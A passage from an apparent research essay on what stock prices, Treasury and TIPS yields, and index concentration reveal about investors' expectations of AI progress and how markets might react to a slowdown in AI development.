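The earliest well-known result concerns the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang used AI to judge which work tasks generative AI could help with or take over, then calculated how much of each company's work consisted of these tasks. According to Borri and colleagues, shares in companies with a high proportion of these tasks rose by about 5% relative to the others after the launch. The effect was stronger at companies with valuable data of their own.

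So in 2022, investors seem to have thought that a company would benefit if AI could do its employees' work, presumably because its costs would fall. But the same AI can often do that work for the company's customers, who may then stop paying the company for it. Whether AI raises or lowers the share price depends on which effect is larger.

*The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) uses share prices to estimate how much more productive AI will make software engineers. It measures how strongly each company's shares move with an index of AI shares. If the shares of companies that employ many programmers rise with the index, investors may expect AI to make those programmers more productive. But many of these companies also sell software, so their share prices reflect both the savings from AI and the sales they may lose to it. The index can also rise because of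 falling interest rates or a bubble, which would make the estimated productivity gain too large.

Shares may also respond differently to open-weight and closed models. Björkegren compared 23 releases of open-weight models with 24 releases of closed ones. In 2023 and 2024, the S&P 500, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. This makes sense if free models reduce the price of AI and the profits of those who sell it. When the 2025 releases are included, however, the difference for the S&P 500 shrinks to about zero, and Google and Amazon do slightly better around open releases. Many of the estimates are not significant in either period, so Björkegren draws no firm conclusion about shares. The results for bonds are clearer. Long-term yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases.

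Some AI news concerns risks rather than capability. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025 to build four daily measures of coverage: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Only exposure to the misinformation measure reliably predicted returns. Shares that responded most positively to it beat those that responded least by 0.49–0.57% a month after standard adjustments.

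The name of this measure is misleading. Shen found that the main stories on the days with the most coverage were about policy, such as the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and voluntary safety commitments by technology companies. Shen therefore thinks the measure tracks how clear AI policy is, and that investors want extra return for holding companies that suffer when policy is unclear. Companies that invest heavily are the most exposed.

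If Shen is right, the effect of a deliberate slowdown on share prices would depend partly on how governments introduced it. A clear rule, such as a fixed waiting period, might do less damage than months of argument about what the rule will be. But Shen proposed this interpretation after seeing the result, and the effect also appears in the years before ChatGPT, when few articles discussed AI risks. The measure may reflect news about technology regulation in general. None of the four measures covers failures of AI systems, so the study cannot show how investors price the dangers that motivate the 2026 proposals.

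### The software sell-off of February 2026

In February 2026 investors began to fear that AI would destroy many software companies' businesses. One cause was rapid improvement in tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which made it easier for companies to build software they would otherwise have bought. J.P. Morgan estimated that software companies lost about $2 trillion in value. According to the Clark Center, their shares fell to a third below their peak of the previous year, while the S&P 500 stood just below its record. Gains in other companies' shares had offset software's losses in the index.

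A share can fall by a third without any drop in current profits. The $100 share in the earlier example, with expected growth of 4% a year and a discount rate of 9%, falls to $67 if investors cut their growth forecast to 1.5%. It also falls to about $67 if they still expect 4% growth but think the business will disappear after 23 years. Software companies were vulnerable because investors had valued their subscriptions as income that would last for decades.

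The best-known expression of the fear was *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm Citrini Research published on 22 February. It is written as a memo from June 2028, by which time AI has succeeded and the economy is in trouble:

1. Companies replace office workers with AI, and their profits rise at first.
2. The workers who lose their jobs, many of them well paid, spend less.
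3. Companies with falling sales cut costs by replacing more workers with AI, which improves as they spend more on it.
4. AI agents that shop around for their users also take away the fees of companies that profit from customers' habits, such as delivery apps and payment networks.

In the memo, American unemployment has passed 10% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. Citrini presented this as a scenario, not a forecast. The third step is the weakest, because it requires that spending fall faster than lower prices and new kinds of work can replace it, and that governments and central banks respond too slowly. But the scenario is important because it describes how a market crash could come from AI progress that is *faster* than expected, and a slowdown would make that crash less likely.

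IBM's shares fell 13% on 23 February, the day after the report came out. The Clark Center attributes the fall to vague worries about what AI means for the company. An event study could not isolate the report's effect, because investors were already worried and other news about AI tools came out at the same time.

The same pattern appeared again in August, when software shares fell after Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue had exceeded $11.5 billion. GitLab fell 4.5% and Elastic 3.9%, according to *Anthropic二季收入超115亿 软件股集体大幅回调* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. These one-day falls are not adjusted for the market's movement, so they are only suggestive, but investors evidently saw some of Anthropic's revenue as money that customers would otherwise have spent on older software.

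The fear had faded by autumn. In August, *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) argued that the sell-off had been a misguided panic that hurt strong companies along with weak ones. Software shares reached their highest level of 2026 on 6 October, as earnings forecasts rose and worries about disruption eased (Sunil, 2026, *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*). AI had kept improving throughout, so investors seem mainly to have changed their minds about how much a given amount of AI progress would harm software companies.

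Software shares may have gained some relief from the prospect of slower AI progress. In September, AI executives had called for a slowdown, and the Nasdaq fell 1% on the next trading day, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). But software shares were also responding to better earnings forecasts, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone how much the calls contributed.

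### Which companies might rise if AI slowed

Software companies that charge per user are the most plausible winners from a slowdown, because AI progress has visibly lowered their share prices, and for a clear reason. Older technology companies such as IBM, which earn money from work that AI might do more cheaply, are in a similar position. These companies would gain most if AI capabilities plateaued, which could remove the threat for years.

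Makers of health products and everyday consumer goods might also do better than the market. Borri and colleagues estimate that both industries have negative exposure. AI does not obviously threaten most of these companies, so the likelier reason is that investors move money into them when AI disappoints. Their gain might therefore last only while investors were leaving AI shares.

The estimates for individual companies are a poor guide to how a slowdown would affect them. AMD's estimated exposure is negative, yet a slowdown that reduced chip orders would cut its sales. Companies that use AI to reduce costs would probably lose a little, since the savings would arrive later.

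How much a software share could gain from a slowdown depends on how much of the threat from AI is still in its price. Suppose a share is worth $100 if AI does the business no harm and $67 if it does serious harm. If investors panic and are sure of the harm, the share trades at $67, and news that removed the threat would lift it by about 50%. If they put the chance of harm at only 30%, it trades at about $90, and the same news would lift it by 11%. After the recovery of 2026, 11% is probably the closer figure for many companies. That gain would only just offset a 10% fall in the whole market, so even companies that benefit from a slowdown might not rise if the slowdown caused a correction.

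## What long-term interest rates say about expected AI progress

Long-term interest rates depend partly on how fast people in general expect to get richer, so they should respond to an expected AI boom regardless of which companies profit from it. Share prices are an imperfect guide to expected AI progress, because AI could transform the economy without making today's AI companies rich.

A government bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it matures. When the bond's price rises, its yield falls. Ordinary US government bonds, called Treasuries, pay a fixed number of dollars, so investors want a yield that covers expected inflation. Payments on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) rise with consumer prices, so their yield is close to the real interest rate, which is the return after inflation. Growth should affect this real rate.

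### Why faster growth should raise real rates

Suppose a woman spends $100 this year and expects to spend $130 next year. An extra dollar is worth less to her when she is richer. A common assumption is that its value is inversely proportional to her spending, so she will lend a dollar now only if she gets at least $1.30 back. If she is also slightly impatient and values next year 1% less than this year, she wants about $1.31. At any lower interest rate, she would rather borrow. If everyone is in her position, nobody will lend until the rate reaches about 31%. If everyone's spending grows only 1%, a rate of about 2% is enough.

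The general relation is:

r = ρ + g/σ − v/(2σ²)

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth of spending, and v is the variance of that growth. σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. In the example σ is 1, so each extra point of growth adds a point to the real rate. If people are less willing to shift spending and σ is 0.5, each extra point of growth adds two points. The last term is negative because people who are unsure of their future income save more as a precaution. If growth has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the last term lowers the real rate by half a point when σ is 1 and by two points when σ is 0.5.

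### The argument that both hope and fear raise rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this relation to two extreme outcomes. In one, AI pushes world economic growth above 30% a year, which raises g. In the other, AI causes human extinction. The risk of extinction raises ρ because people care less about money they may not live to spend, and a 1% yearly risk adds about one percentage point to the real rate. Expecting either outcome should raise real rates, although the two affect share prices in opposite ways.

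In the January 2023 blog post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

The paper's evidence on growth comes from forecasts and interest rates in up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, the real rate rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates, so an AI effect of a few tenths of a point could easily go unnoticed.

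Low rates are also stronger evidence against investors being confident of explosive growth than against their giving it a modest chance. Suppose the real rate will be 2% for ten years, then either stay there or jump to 31%. If investors were certain of the jump, a 30-year bond would yield about 20%. If they gave it a 10% chance, the bond would yield only about 2.4%, because the rate would most likely stay at 2%. Even at a 50% chance, it would yield only about 4.4%.

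The economics blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) objects to the argument itself, saying that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept one version of this point. If AI creates new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich they become, and they will keep saving. The same is true if people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's. People may also not save less in response to a small risk of extinction, and some may save for the futures in which they survive.

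Inequality is a more serious problem, because the argument assumes that the people who buy bonds share in the growth. Caleb Maresca of New York University has built a model in which many of them don't. Growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found the opposite, that rates rise because people race to own wealth before automation arrives. Theory alone evidently cannot settle whether expected AI progress raises or lowers interest rates.

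### What yields did around model releases

Yields have moved in the opposite direction from the one expected. In the July 2026 version of their event study, Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on long-term Treasuries and TIPS fell around 30 release dates for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The fall lasted about six weeks, usually starting two or three weeks before the release, and was more than ten basis points at some maturities.

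The study uses three tests to see whether chance could explain the result:

- The permutation test is the comparison with random dates described earlier, repeated 5,000 times. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and after a correction for testing many bonds at once, the p-value is 0.04, which means that chance alone would produce so extreme a result about 4% of the time. With 30 days on each side it is 0.13.
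- The time-shift test keeps the release dates but slides the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The corrected p-values are 0.08 for the shorter window and 0.15 for the longer one.
- The rank correlation test asks whether yields fell most around the releases that most impressed forecasters on Metaculus. Over the shorter window they did, with a correlation of 0.50 for ten-year Treasuries and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS. Over the longer window the correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance.

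The evidence that yields fell is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that they stayed down for six weeks is weaker.

Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases around which Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI closer. For these releases, the corrected p-value in the permutation test is 0.007 over the shorter window. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13. The pattern held when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one release, and when they controlled for economic surprises and market volatility.

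The study's first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), and its September 2025 version covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, including those of DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight. The 2026 version covers releases from ChatGPT in November 2022 through December 2025 and moves DeepSeek to a supplementary test. In September 2025, Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the falling yields as a sign that investors expected less consumption growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Following this interpretation, MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* said investors might doubt that AI would do much for living standards. The 2026 version still offers this interpretation, but it adds several others and concludes only that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

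### Four explanations for the fall

If the standard relation holds and σ is 0.5, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Across 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points a year, which would eliminate most of the usual growth in living standards in rich countries. It is hard to believe that investors became so pessimistic while they were bidding up AI shares.

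**Less weight on extreme outcomes.** The same fall in yields could mean that each release cut the yearly chance investors assign to extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points in total. Investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of about 3% or more, then lower it each time AI surprised them. The relative price of Treasuries and TIPS is further evidence against this as the whole explanation. It moved at longer maturities, but a change in the probability of extinction should not affect it, because extinction would make both kinds of bond equally worthless.

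AI could lower long-term interest rates by increasing demand for safe assets. In Maresca's model, AI shifts wealth to people who own risky assets. People who rely on wages and safe bonds expect to become poorer and spend less, even though total growth rises, so they accept a lower yield on those bonds. The bond investment firm PIMCO similarly suggests that workers who fear losing their jobs to AI save more. Andrews and Farboodi describe a model by Ricardo Caballero in which the gains from AI go to wealthy households, who save much of them and so push interest rates down.

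Howard Kung, James Paron and Hanno Lustig argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that good AI news makes government debt safer, because faster growth raises tax revenue a lot and spending only a little. Using rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, they calculate that when growth slows, government spending falls by only about eight cents for each dollar of lost revenue. An extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt, about 4%, and lower yields by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced it in.

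On this account, a slight rise in investors' growth forecasts could have caused the same fall in yields as a cut in those forecasts. Kung and colleagues put the fall in ten-year yields at 9 basis points over 15 days, which would require only about 0.013 points of extra growth.

The account has weaknesses. Congress might spend the windfall on tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003. The calculation also depends on budget surpluses after 2055, because the budget is forecast to be in deficit overall until then. If investors had come to see default as less likely, insurance against it should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of that insurance, though they looked only at five-year contracts. Lower inflation risk could explain part of the fall in ordinary yields, but yields also fell on TIPS, which already protect their owners from inflation.

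Demand for safe assets seems the most plausible of the four explanations, because it is consistent with both optimism about AI profits and falling yields. But nobody has shown that the people buying bonds around model releases are worried about their wages.

### Open and closed models

Björkegren's results complicate all of these explanations. Long-term Treasury yields fell by about ten basis points around the median release of a closed model, but rose by about ten around the median release of an open-weight one. When Björkegren pooled the two kinds, the effect was roughly zero. Corporate bonds showed the same pattern, and TIPS showed a weaker version of it.

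If yields fell because AI progress makes growth faster and government debt safer, open-weight models should lower yields too, since they also raise productivity. The explanation based on inequality fits better, because closed models may concentrate the gains among the owners of a few companies, while open ones spread them to businesses and households that expect to spend more. Björkegren mentions the distribution of gains as one of several possible explanations but does not test it.

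The rise around open releases is also less certain than the fall around closed ones, because in some tests Björkegren could not distinguish it from the general upward trend in yields. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date closer and those that moved it further away. So part of the apparent response to good news about AI progress may be a response to who made that progress.

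### What yields near 5% show

*US Treasury yields near 25-year highs* (Rao, 2026) reports that ten-year Treasuries yielded about 5% for much of the autumn of 2026, and that the 30-year yield briefly reached its highest level since 2002. These high yields are not necessarily the rise that Chow and colleagues predicted. If investors expect inflation of 2.5%, a 5% yield is a real rate of only 2.5%. With σ at 1 and impatience at 1%, that is consistent with growth of 1.5% a year.

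High yields also have more ordinary causes. Oil cost $108 a barrel in early November because of the conflict between the United States and Iran. Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Fall as Oil Prices Drop* (2026) lists oil, expected Federal Reserve policy and worries about AI among the causes of one day's move in yields. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), the economist Robin Brooks blames government deficits for high yields.

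AI may have raised yields through data-centre construction rather than expected progress. Long Yue's article *10年期收益率单周骤降17基点！AI交易动荡重燃美债避险属性* on Wallstreetcn explains that this building stimulated the economy and added to inflation, while technology companies' borrowing competed with the government's. Sales of investment-grade corporate bonds were up about 29% from the year before. PIMCO thinks the effect of this borrowing is overstated and that expected Federal Reserve policy matters more. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) adds that the competition is strongest when AI companies' bonds closely resemble Treasuries, and that resemblance had begun to weaken.

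High yields are consistent with the event studies. PIMCO tracked the real interest rate investors expect for a five-year period starting five years ahead. This rate rose by about 100 basis points after January 2023, but it fell by a total of about 100 on the 43 days when five developers released important models, so it rose by about 200 on the other days. This comparison is cruder than Andrews and Farboodi's, but it shows how AI news could lower yields while other forces raised them by more. The level of yields in late 2026 is therefore very weak evidence about expected AI progress.

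### Would yields cushion a fall in shares?

If a slowdown in AI reduced yields, the lower discount rate would partly offset the effect of lower profit forecasts on stock prices. Whether yields would fall depends on how AI affects them.

| How AI affects yields | Yields if AI slows | Effect on a fall in AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Progress raises expected growth or the chance of extreme outcomes | Fall | Cushions it |
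| Progress lowers expected growth | Rise | Deepens it |
| Progress lowers the chance of extreme outcomes | Rise, if slower progress makes them likelier again | Deepens it |
| Progress increases demand for safe assets | Rise as fears for wages fade, though a panic could lower them first | Deepens it, after a possible early cushion |
| Progress improves government finances | Rise | Deepens it |
| Building adds to inflation and borrowing | Fall | Cushions it |

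The effect of a slowdown on long-term yields depends on whether construction or AI capability slows. If construction slows, less borrowing and weaker demand for chips should reduce yields. A capability plateau would also reduce yields if it stopped construction, but it could push them up by reversing the fall that followed earlier model releases. This reversal is uncertain, because yields did not rise around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi classed as disappointing.

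A fall in share prices can also lower yields, as frightened investors move into bonds. In mid-October 2026, the ten-year yield fell about 17 basis points in a week while the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost 5.5%. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, notes that yields dropped on 15 October despite two reports of higher-than-expected inflation. Long Yue adds that funds that had bet against Treasuries made the move larger when they bought them back. But Brooks found that another sell-off in AI shares in early November had essentially no effect on long-term yields. Bonds may cushion a fall in shares when investors fear a weaker economy, but may not when they are more worried about inflation or deficits.

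A fall in yields would offset only part of a large loss in AI shares. In the earlier example of a company whose fast growth lasts five years instead of eight, the shares lose 36% at a discount rate of 10%. If the slowdown also lowers the discount rate by half a point, they lose 30%, and if it raises the rate by half a point, they lose 41%. Yields matter more for companies whose profits don't depend on AI. The $100 share with steady growth of 4% would gain 11% from a half-point fall in the discount rate and lose 9% from a half-point rise.

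## How far stock indexes depend on a few AI companies

A fall in AI shares becomes a stock market correction only if AI companies make up enough of the index to pull it down, or if other shares fall with them. The ten largest companies made up almost 40% of the S&P 500 in September 2026, up from 17% in 2015 (Carlson, 2026, *It's a Concentrated World*). The risk from this concentration depends on what else those companies contribute to the index and whether they tend to fall together.

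### Value, return and profits

One measure of concentration in a stock index is a group's share of value, which is the combined market value of the group's companies divided by the value of the whole index. The larger this share, the more the index drops when the group drops by a given amount.

A group's share of return is the fraction of an index's rise or fall over a period that came from that group. If a group of companies with 40% of the index's value gains 20% while the others gain 5%, the index gains 11%. The group contributes 8 of those 11 percentage points, so its share of the return is 73%. InvestmentNews' *AI frenzy masks fragile market foundations as macro cracks widen* (2026) reports that the index provider FTSE Russell found that 13 companies out of about 4,250, all with ties to AI, produced roughly half of the gains in its All-World index during April 2026.

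A company's share of an index's gain or loss depends heavily on the period measured, and it is useless when the index barely moves. *Beneath the Index*, a pseudonymous market newsletter (Der Stieg, 2026), calculates that Nvidia took 28.89 points off the S&P 500 in the week to 4 December. The index lost only 0.42 points that week, so by this measure Nvidia accounted for almost 70 times the total loss.

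The "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) made up 33% of the S&P 500's value in October 2025, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures in City AM's *Should we be worried about AI market concentration?*. If they traded at 24 times forward earnings, Mike Wilson's figure for April 2026, and the rest of the index traded at 20 times, they would earn about 29% of the index's expected profits. That share would be between 27% and 31% if the rest traded at 18 to 22 times. This estimate is rough because the 33% and Wilson's figure are six months apart, but it suggests that expected profits account for most of the seven companies' weight in the index.

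Goldman Sachs estimated that AI investment would produce about 40% of the growth in S&P 500 earnings in 2026. That is a share of the increase in earnings, not the share of total earnings that AI companies receive.

### How a large company moves an index

In the S&P 500, each company's weight is its market value divided by the total market value of all the companies, counting only shares that the public can trade. The index's return is the sum of each company's weight multiplied by its return. If companies that make up 40% of the index fall 30% and the rest do not move, the index falls 12% (0.40 × 30%).

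If a few AI companies make up 40% of an index and their shares fall 30%, the index falls 12%, assuming other shares don't change. The companies then make up about 32% of the index (28 out of 88), so a second 30% fall would lower it by only another 9.5%.

A group of AI companies with a 40% weight in an index has to fall 25% to lower the index by 10% if the other shares don't move. The group has to fall only 17.5% if the other shares fall 5%, but 32.5% if they rise 5%. Price changes in the other 60% of the index therefore matter about as much as those in the AI companies.

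On 4 December 2026, the S&P 500 fell 1.5% after reports that OpenAI's revenue was behind its targets, although more stocks in the index rose than fell, according to KTBB's *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Technology shares dropped by more than 3.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Technology makes up 35% of the index, according to Der Stieg, so the sector accounted for about 1.3 percentage points of the index's fall, or roughly nine-tenths of it. All the other companies together lost about 0.2% of their value.

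Nvidia, one of about 500 companies in the index, fell 7.8% that Friday. Its shares had ended Thursday almost exactly where they began the week, so nearly all of the 28.89 points Nvidia took off the index came on Friday. Those 28.89 points were 27% of the index's 109-point drop.

An equal-weighted index of 500 companies gives each one a weight of 0.2%. Der Stieg calculated that an equal-weighted basket of the S&P 500's companies gained 0.83% that week, while the ordinary index was flat.

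### Which companies count as AI companies

Published figures for AI's share of the S&P 500 differ mostly because they include different companies. The table also shows how far the index would fall if each group lost 30% and all other share prices did not change.

| Group | Share of the S&P 500's value | Date | Fall in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Micron | About 10% | December 2026 | 3% |
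| Magnificent Seven | 33% | October 2025 | 10% |
| Technology sector | 35% | December 2026 | 11% |
| Ten largest companies | Almost 40% | September 2026 | 12% |
| The Bank of England's AI basket | About half | June 2026 | 15% |

The first row is a narrow count of chipmakers. It is approximate because it comes from dividing each company's effect on the index, as Der Stieg reports it, by the company's return for the week.

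The Magnificent Seven and the ten largest companies are poor stand-ins for AI, though they are often used that way. Both groups include Apple, which makes most of its money from phones, and leave out AMD and Micron. The exact weight of the ten largest is also uncertain. *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (Greenberg, 2026) put it at a record 43% in July. The difference from Carlson's figure may come from two months of price changes, or from how each source counts Alphabet, which has two share classes in the index.

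The technology sector leaves out three of the four biggest hyperscalers, because index providers place Alphabet and Meta in communication services and Amazon among consumer companies. It also includes software companies that AI may harm.

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* gives the broadest count, at half of the index. It built its basket of AI companies from the holdings of AI-focused investment funds. Managers of these funds have reason to define AI broadly, and the basket includes companies with large businesses that have little to do with AI. The figure is therefore a better measure of how much of the index *could* react to AI news than of how much of its value depends on AI.

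The Bank used the June 2026 list of companies for every year, including 2022, when the share was about a quarter. The increase since 2022 therefore shows how much faster today's AI companies have grown than the rest of today's index. It is little evidence of which companies an investor in 2022 would have called AI companies.

### Comparison with 2000 and earlier peaks

The ten largest companies held roughly a quarter of the S&P 500 at the peak of the dot-com boom in March 2000, far less than now. The technology sector's weight has changed much less. It was 35% in October 2025, which City AM describes as similar to the dot-com bubble. By June 2026 it had climbed well above the levels of that era, according to The Business Times' *US tech stocks’ market dominance presents new risks* (2026). Der Stieg puts it at about 35% again in December, after the autumn's falls, though the newsletter may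 sort companies slightly differently. A few giants now hold most of the sector's value, which was spread across many companies in 2000.

The Bank of England found that the five largest companies made up nearly 30% of the index in October 2025, the most in half a century, as reported in AGCC's *Market watch Bank of England warns over AI stock bubble*. In the 1960s the dominant companies included AT&T, General Motors and IBM, whose businesses had less in common than those of today's leaders.

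By the IMF's measure, stock market concentration in October 2025 was already higher than in the dot-com period, according to The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). The IMF uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the square of each company's share of the total value, so large companies count for much more than small ones. Dividing 1 by the result gives the "effective number" of companies, which is how many equally sized companies would be just as concentrated. For 500 equal companies, it is 500. If ten equal companies hold 17% of the value and 490 equal companies hold the rest, it is about 230. If the ten hold 40%, it is about 60. The real numbers are lower because companies within each group differ in size.

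The comparison with 2000 is more favourable to today's market when it takes profits into account. Cisco, briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000, traded at more than 100 times its expected profit, over four times the ratio for the largest technology companies in April 2026. Today's leaders could still disappoint, but they already earn most of the profits that investors are paying for.

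### The Nasdaq and markets abroad

The Nasdaq Composite covers nearly all the shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, including all of the Magnificent Seven, and depends more on technology than the S&P 500 does. On two bad days for AI shares, 20 November and 4 December, it fell about one and a half times as far as the S&P 500. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which has only 30 companies and weights them by share price, fell about half as far as the S&P 500. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) reports the figures for 20 November, and KTBB reports those for 4 December.

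| Index | 20 November 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −5.3% | −2.4% |
| S&P 500 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −1.9% | −0.8% |
| Kospi (South Korea) | More than −5% | −5.0% |
| Nikkei 225 (Japan) | More than −5% | −2.7% |

South Korea's market fell at least as much as the Nasdaq on 4 December because its largest companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make memory chips for AI data centres. Taiwan's index depends even more on a single company, TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Investors who buy Korean or Taiwanese shares to diversify away from American technology may therefore be increasing their exposure to AI.

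In Japan, much of the exposure to AI comes from SoftBank, an investment company that backed OpenAI early. Its shares were up 15% in Tokyo on 4 December before the report about OpenAI's revenue, but finished the day down 7%. The Nikkei weights companies mainly by share price, so a company's influence on the index can be out of proportion to its size.

British shares are much less exposed to AI companies, but the Bank of England expects that a correction in AI shares could significantly affect share prices worldwide. European indexes did fall sharply on 20 November, though they were mixed on 4 December.

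A global index fund protects investors from a fall in American AI stocks less than its name suggests. The United States made up nearly 55% of the world's share market in 2025, up from 30% two decades earlier, according to the IMF's *Rising Financial Stability Risks*. The Bank of England estimates that the S&P 500 alone makes up about half of the world market. If AI companies are half of the S&P 500, then American AI companies make up about a quarter of a global fund, before counting TSMC, Samsung or SoftBank.

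### Savers who never chose AI shares

Many workers have never picked the shares in their pension. American and British employers often enrol staff in a retirement plan automatically and put their contributions in a default fund, which typically holds a mix of share and bond index funds. If 80% of a default fund is in global shares, about 20% of a worker's savings in that fund is in American AI companies.

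An index fund holds companies in proportion to their market value, so when AI stocks rise faster than others, they become a larger part of the fund even if investors don't buy more. The share of an S&P 500 fund invested in today's AI companies roughly doubled this way between the end of 2022 and June 2026.

New listings add to this dependence. When SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the exchange, funds that track the index had to buy its shares whatever their managers thought of the price. The Bank of England warned in July that share sales by several large AI companies could materially increase concentration. A saver can reduce their exposure with an equal-weighted fund, but would then hold less of the companies that have produced most of the recent gains.

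### Does concentration make a market dangerous?

A few companies have long produced most of the stock market's gains. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder studied about 25,000 American companies listed at some time between 1926 and 2016. The best-performing 4% accounted for all the wealth that shares created beyond what safe government bills would have earned. The other 96% together only matched the bills. It is therefore normal for a few companies to grow enormous, and an index fund benefits because it is certain to own them.

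However, Bessembinder's result shows where past gains came from. It does not imply that companies that are already very large will keep outperforming, or that their prices are right.

Carlson makes a related argument, that concentration is a feature of rising markets. He cites research by Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan, who found that the S&P 500's returns were above average when concentration was rising and below average when it was falling. This is partly arithmetic, because when the largest companies do well, they raise both the index and their own weight in it. But if AI companies lost their lead, concentration would fall, and such periods have had below-average returns. Carlson also notes that other countries' markets are even more concentrated. This shows that investors can tolerate concentration, though it can involve sharp losses, such as the Kospi's 5% fall in a day.

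If AI shares fall, gains in other shares can offset some of the losses. In 2000 the S&P 500 lost about 9%, including dividends, while an equal-weighted version gained almost 10%, as investors left technology for cheaper companies. But in 2002, after a recession, both fell, the standard index by about 22% and the equal-weighted version by about 18%.

On 4 December 2026, health-care shares rose 1.6% and shares of companies that make everyday goods rose 1.0%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026). These gains are only partly evidence that money moved out of AI, because other news also lifted some shares that day. A weak jobs report lowered bond yields, which helped homebuilders' shares, and the grocer Kroger rose 3.8% after reporting good profits.

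Other shares are also expensive, so they have less room to rise than they did in 2000. The Bank of England measures how expensive shares are with the excess CAPE yield, which is companies' average profits over ten years divided by their share prices, minus the real yield on government bonds. A low figure means shareholders get little extra return for taking risk. Even without the 30 companies that JPMorgan considers most affected by AI, the figure for the S&P 500 was around its lowest since 2007. The Bank adds that hedge funds with losses on shares might have to sell other investments, including government bonds, which could spread a fall that began with AI to other markets.

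The size of the largest companies matters most if they all fall together. Suppose that ten companies each make up 4% of an index, and that each share's yearly return has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If the returns are unrelated, gains at some companies offset losses at others, and the group adds a standard deviation of only about 4 points to the index. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5, it adds about 9 points, and if they move in lockstep, it adds 12. The general formula, for *n* companies with combined weight *w*, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, is:

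Effect on the index = w × σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n]

AI companies' share prices don't always move together. In the week to 4 December, Micron gained 12% and AMD 6%, while Nvidia lost 8% and Microsoft 9%. But on 4 December itself, Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD each fell about 8%, and CoreWeave fell 12%. News about a single company, such as the Senate's questions about Nvidia chips that reached China, can leave its rivals unharmed or even help them. Doubts about what customers will pay for AI affect almost every company in the supply chain, because these companies buy from and own stakes in one another. In November the Bank of England called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that this made stress in one area more likely to spread.

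The danger to the index depends on the kind of slowdown. If a slowdown in building cut the value of the four chipmakers in the table by 40% and no other shares moved, the S&P 500 would lose about 4%, far short of a correction. If a revenue shortfall cut the value of every company in the Bank of England's broad basket by 25%, the index would lose more than 12% unless other shares rose.

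## What markets did when a slowdown was in the news

If AI companies are large enough to cause a correction, news of an AI slowdown should lower the S&P 500 as well as chipmakers' shares. Investors received such news at least six times between January 2025 and December 2026. The table shows changes in closing prices over one trading day unless it gives another period.

| Date | News | Kind of slowdown | Chipmakers | Hyperscalers | S&P 500 |
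|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek's cheap, capable model | Building slowdown, through efficiency | Nvidia −17.0%, Broadcom −17.4% | Alphabet −4%, Microsoft −2%, Amazon flat, Meta +2% | −1.5% |
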